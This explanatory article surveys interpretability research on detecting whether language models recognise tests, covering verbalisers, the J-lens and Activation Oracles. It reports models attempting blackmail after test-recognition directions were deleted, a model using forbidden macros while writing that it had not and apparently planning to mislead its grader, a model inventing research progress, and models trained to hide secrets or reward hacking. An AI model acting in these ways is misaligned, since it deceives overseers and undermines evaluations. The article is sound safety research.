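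The researchers chose 5% as the threshold because the method also flagged 2 of 50 sessions in which Anthropic's own staff used Claude for programming. Both sessions were about designing evaluations. With only 50 sessions, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%, so an evaluation with a rate just above 5% doesn't stand out much, but rates of 16% and 26% do.

The figure for SWE-bench may also mix recognising the benchmark with suspecting a test. Some explanations mentioned the benchmark by name, but a model can recognise a famous set of problems without considering whether anyone is observing it.

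On the blackmail test, the method found less suspicion than the model openly expressed. One reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. But the explanations didn't mention the suspicion even right next to the words in which the model stated it. The method can evidently miss a suspicion even as the model writes it down, so a low rate of detected suspicion is poor evidence that a model suspects nothing.

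### Changing how much there is to suspect

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no right answer to compare their measure with, so they changed things that should make a model more or less suspicious that it was being tested and checked whether the measure changed accordingly. One such check compared evaluations with ordinary use.

The researchers also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had measured a compound in the lab and wanted to know which of four substances it was. Measured awareness of being tested was lower or unchanged on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

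They also changed the hidden states directly. They took the difference between the hidden states for two matching prompts, only one of which included a statement that the model was being tested. Adding a small multiple of this difference raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness. This happened even on exam questions where the model never mentioned a test.

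In the second result, the verbaliser put into words a "test" signal that the researchers had added to the hidden states. This shows that the verbaliser can detect such a signal, but not that the signal is there when nobody has added it. The rewritten prompts avoid this problem, but the hidden states may contain traces of the multiple-choice format. The verbaliser could use those traces to identify the text as an exam even if the model under study did not represent it as one.

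A smaller experiment provides better evidence that an explanation can capture something the model uses. The system prompt contained a line of code that gave a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The explanations mentioned both the reward and the possibility that this was an alignment test. The researchers took the explanation for one token of the system prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty" and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's hidden state at that token. This made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did.

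The edit changed only how the explanation described the reward, so it can't have worked just by making the word for the new answer more likely. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Explanations have also led to findings that anyone with the training data could verify. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message entirely in Russian. The user was drinking vodka at three in the morning, but the explanations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka". When the researchers replaced the vodka with champagne, the model still answered in Russian. They suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

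In the later audit, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and wrote in its program that it hadn't. According to the explanations, it was thinking about how to mislead whoever graded the task, but its output contained no such reasoning.

### Deleting "fake" and "fictional"

The J-lens can serve as a partly independent check because it applies a fixed calculation to the hidden state, with no second language model that could embellish the result. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* described several audits that used the J-lens, including one of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the announcement of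 the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

The researchers then deleted the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, including "scenario", "simulation" and "testing", and had the model respond 30 times to each of six versions of the scenario.

| | Unaltered model | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that call the scenario a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts at blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

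This is the most direct evidence here that recognising a test can change what a model does, though most of the model's restraint had other causes. After the deletion, the model still refused in the large majority of responses and gave ethical reasons, such as that blackmail is wrong whatever the circumstances.

The fall from 71% to 3% is partly built into the method, because deleting J-lens directions makes the model less likely to say the corresponding words. That doesn't explain the attempts at blackmail, but the deletion might also damage the model in a way that makes it less careful. The table can't rule this out, because it compares the edited model only with the unaltered one and not with a model that has had the directions for 28 unrelated words deleted. The unaltered model also stated its suspicion openly in most of its responses, so the experiment doesn't show how much an unwritten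 suspicion affects the model's behaviour.

In another of these audits, Claude Opus 4.5 searched the internet for interpretability research, and an automated auditor gave it made-up results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" as the model read them. The model's answer left out the results and described invented research progress instead. Someone who read only the answer might have thought that the model had overlooked the results, when it had probably recognised the deception.

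*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the lens with the explanations on a larger scale, using a simple score. The score is the average log probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words. The researchers looked at about 94,000 places where Opus 4.6 was about to begin a turn in an audit. The explanations indicated awareness of a test at 198 of them. The lens score distinguished these from a sample of the others with an AUC of 0.853. It also fell on all eleven evaluations when the prompts became more realistic, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.

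This much agreement makes it unlikely that the verbaliser invented the suspicions, but the two methods don't always agree. In the conversation about vodka, the explanations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, but the lens showed no specifically Russian words there at the layer the researchers examined. The lens may have missed a concept that the model held in another form, or the verbaliser may have added it. The first seems more likely, because the model also answered in Russian in the version with champagne, so something other than the vodka must have led it to do so.

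### A secret word that researchers can check

Researchers can get around the lack of a right answer by planting the hidden content themselves. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) did this in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* with a version of the game Taboo. They trained Gemma 2 9B on 300 conversations in which an assistant gives hints about a word, such as "moon", and a user tries to guess it. The word appeared in neither the training conversations nor the prompts, so the model had to infer it from the hints. Further examples trained the model not to reveal the word when pressed.

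In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used such models to test a method related to the verbaliser. An Activation Oracle is a language model that takes hidden states together with a question about them and answers in ordinary language. It starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Training on about a million examples teaches it to answer questions about a model's instructions, to classify texts and to predict the words before or after the place where the states came from. To insert a state v, the researchers add it to the oracle's own state h at a placeholder token, after scaling it to the same length:

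h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

In the Taboo test, a user demanded the secret word and the model answered without revealing it. The oracle received the hidden states from this exchange, along with the question "What is the secret word in this text?" It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, which was based on the logit lens.

Apart from lucky guesses, the oracle must have gotten the word almost entirely from the hidden states. It started as a copy of the original Gemma, which had never learned the secret, and its training included no states from the Taboo models.

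Results for other kinds of secret were closer. Some models had to follow an encoded instruction without revealing it. For these, the oracle was right 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. Cywiński and colleagues did better than both with a simple trick: they wrote the beginning of the model's answer themselves, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This revealed the instruction more than 90% of the time. As with the rare facts that a model doesn't state, the right prompt may reveal information that seems accessible only through hidden states.

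The oracle scored 21%, but many of its errors may have occurred because the secret word wasn't active in the hidden state, rather than because the oracle misread it. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse to give its secret without representing it internally. The oracle still answers in those cases because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty. An auditor who didn't know the word would get about four wrong answers for every right one and couldn't tell them apart by their wording.

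The result depends heavily on which hidden states the oracle receives. One version, with narrower training, found the word 4.4% of the time when given the states for the whole prompt and 21.6% when given only the state at the start of the assistant's turn. The choice of token can make as much difference as the choice of method. Karvonen and colleagues note that in a real audit, where nobody knows the answer, it may be hard to tell which tokens work best.

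How researchers train the secret-keeping models also affects how well these methods work. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, an earlier study of Taboo models, reported success rates between 16.5% and 35% for the logit lens's top-ranked token. Cywiński and colleagues also found such methods effective in an early draft of their own work, but then realised that the narrow training had left unusually obvious traces of the secret in the hidden states. To prevent this, they mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data. High success rates on a model trained to keep a single secret may therefore be weak evidence about an ordinary model.

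Another test examined whether an oracle only reconstructs the prompt from the hidden states. The researchers taught models the favourite foods, sports and other details of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle the states for a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle named the right detail about 14% of the time for the three open-weight models, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy, and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. The details weren't in the sentence, so the oracle must have been using more than the words of the prompt.

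### A good reconstruction with false sentences

Explanations from natural language autoencoders often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text didn't refer to. Readers can catch that kind of error by checking the text, but they can't check a statement about what the model suspects in the same way.

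Training on reconstruction does little to prevent these errors, because a false detail on the right topic still helps the reconstructor produce roughly the right vector. If a hidden state represents Korean history, for example, the verbaliser can name any Korean chronicle and help the reconstructor, whether or not the text mentions that chronicle.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used 40 conversations to test whether a language model could pick the true explanation of a hidden state over a false one. When the alternative was an explanation of a different state, the model chose correctly in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was an equally fluent explanation of the same state with one, two or four claims falsified, it chose correctly only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An explanation can therefore identify its hidden state perfectly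 and still be little help in deciding whether a particular claim about that state, such as "the model thinks this is a test", is true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend reading explanations for their general themes. In their checks, statements about themes were true more often than statements about specific details, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true statement also made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but only on average, so this test can't show whether a single statement is true.

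Their measure of awareness doesn't fully follow this advice, since it counts a transcript as aware if just one of 50 explanations refers to testing. If the verbaliser invented such a reference for one token in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). But the same rule applied to the ordinary conversations, where the rate was below 1%, so the comparison between evaluations and real use is more trustworthy than any single rate. The researchers present the measure as relative, and warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

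It is unclear whether more training would help. In the original study, the rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that standard training adds more and more unsupported details to the explanations, even as they become more useful for predicting what a model will do. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether explanations can reveal a model's hidden knowledge, show that a hint has misled it, or show that it is silently making something up. Performance improved on every test early in training, but longer training could make it worse on some.

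Both studies also propose remedies. Bazzani and Mossing let the verbaliser use hidden states from several layers and positions, and also found ways to reduce false claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* changes what the reconstructor predicts. When it predicts only an average vector, two explanations that lead to the same vector may earn the same reward, even if one fits a much wider range of hidden states. The new method, Flow-NLA, predicts the whole range of states that fit an explanation, so training can reward the two explanations differently. In tests on three model families, this slowed the growth of unsupported details without making the explanations less useful.

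### Whose conclusion is it?

Even a true explanation may describe a conclusion that the verbaliser or the oracle drew, rather than the model. Anthropic's alignment blog gives the example of a model whose hidden state contains several clues about a user that the model hasn't combined. An oracle trained to guess where people come from might combine them and correctly answer that the user is Irish, though the model never reached that conclusion. A verbaliser or an oracle could likewise combine an artificial name, a convenient affair and a deadline on the same day into a suspicion of being tested that the model never had.

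Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that their verbaliser receives only one hidden state, not the whole text, so it has less material for drawing its own conclusions. It also works without a question, and its output mentioned Russian unprompted. Asking an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian already suggests an answer. Both arguments are reasonable, but the researchers call the first one speculative, and one hidden state can contain a lot about the text before it.

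One test of the explanations used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide this aim. It had learned about these biases from invented documents, including a fictitious Oxford study. Anthropic reports that an automated auditor with access to the explanations, but not to the training data, uncovered the hidden aim in 12% to 15% of attempts. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

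The explanations sometimes named the Oxford study, even for prompts that had nothing to do with it. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained the invented documents, and a vague hint in the hidden state might have been enough for it to name the study. This hardly matters to an auditor, since the hidden aim was real and the explanations helped to find it, but it weakens the claim that the model was thinking about the study at that moment. The Taboo result is stronger evidence on this point, despite its modest success rate, because the oracle had not learned the secret word beforehand.

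The J-lens avoids this problem but raises another. A word in its list may refer to the situation, to the topic or to something the model has considered and rejected. The J-lens researchers point out that "fictional" can appear because a user is asking about novels, and they suggest that a language model could filter out such cases. Even when the word refers to the scenario, its presence does not amount to a belief, because a belief should also affect what the model does in a range of circumstances. The deletion experiment tested one such effect, whether the model attempts blackmail.

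Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would take much less compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that its answer might also reflect its suspicion, but they prefer the hidden states because a model rereading the whole conversation can combine clues that it hadn't combined while responding, and because it might not answer honestly. The verbaliser doesn't have the target model's reasons to conceal anything, since it is rewarded in training for conveying as much of the hidden state as possible. It may still be unable to put some of that information into words. The researchers mention models with a backdoor, where a particular trigger in the prompt sets off an unwanted behaviour. Such a model may be unable to describe its trigger even though other methods can detect it.
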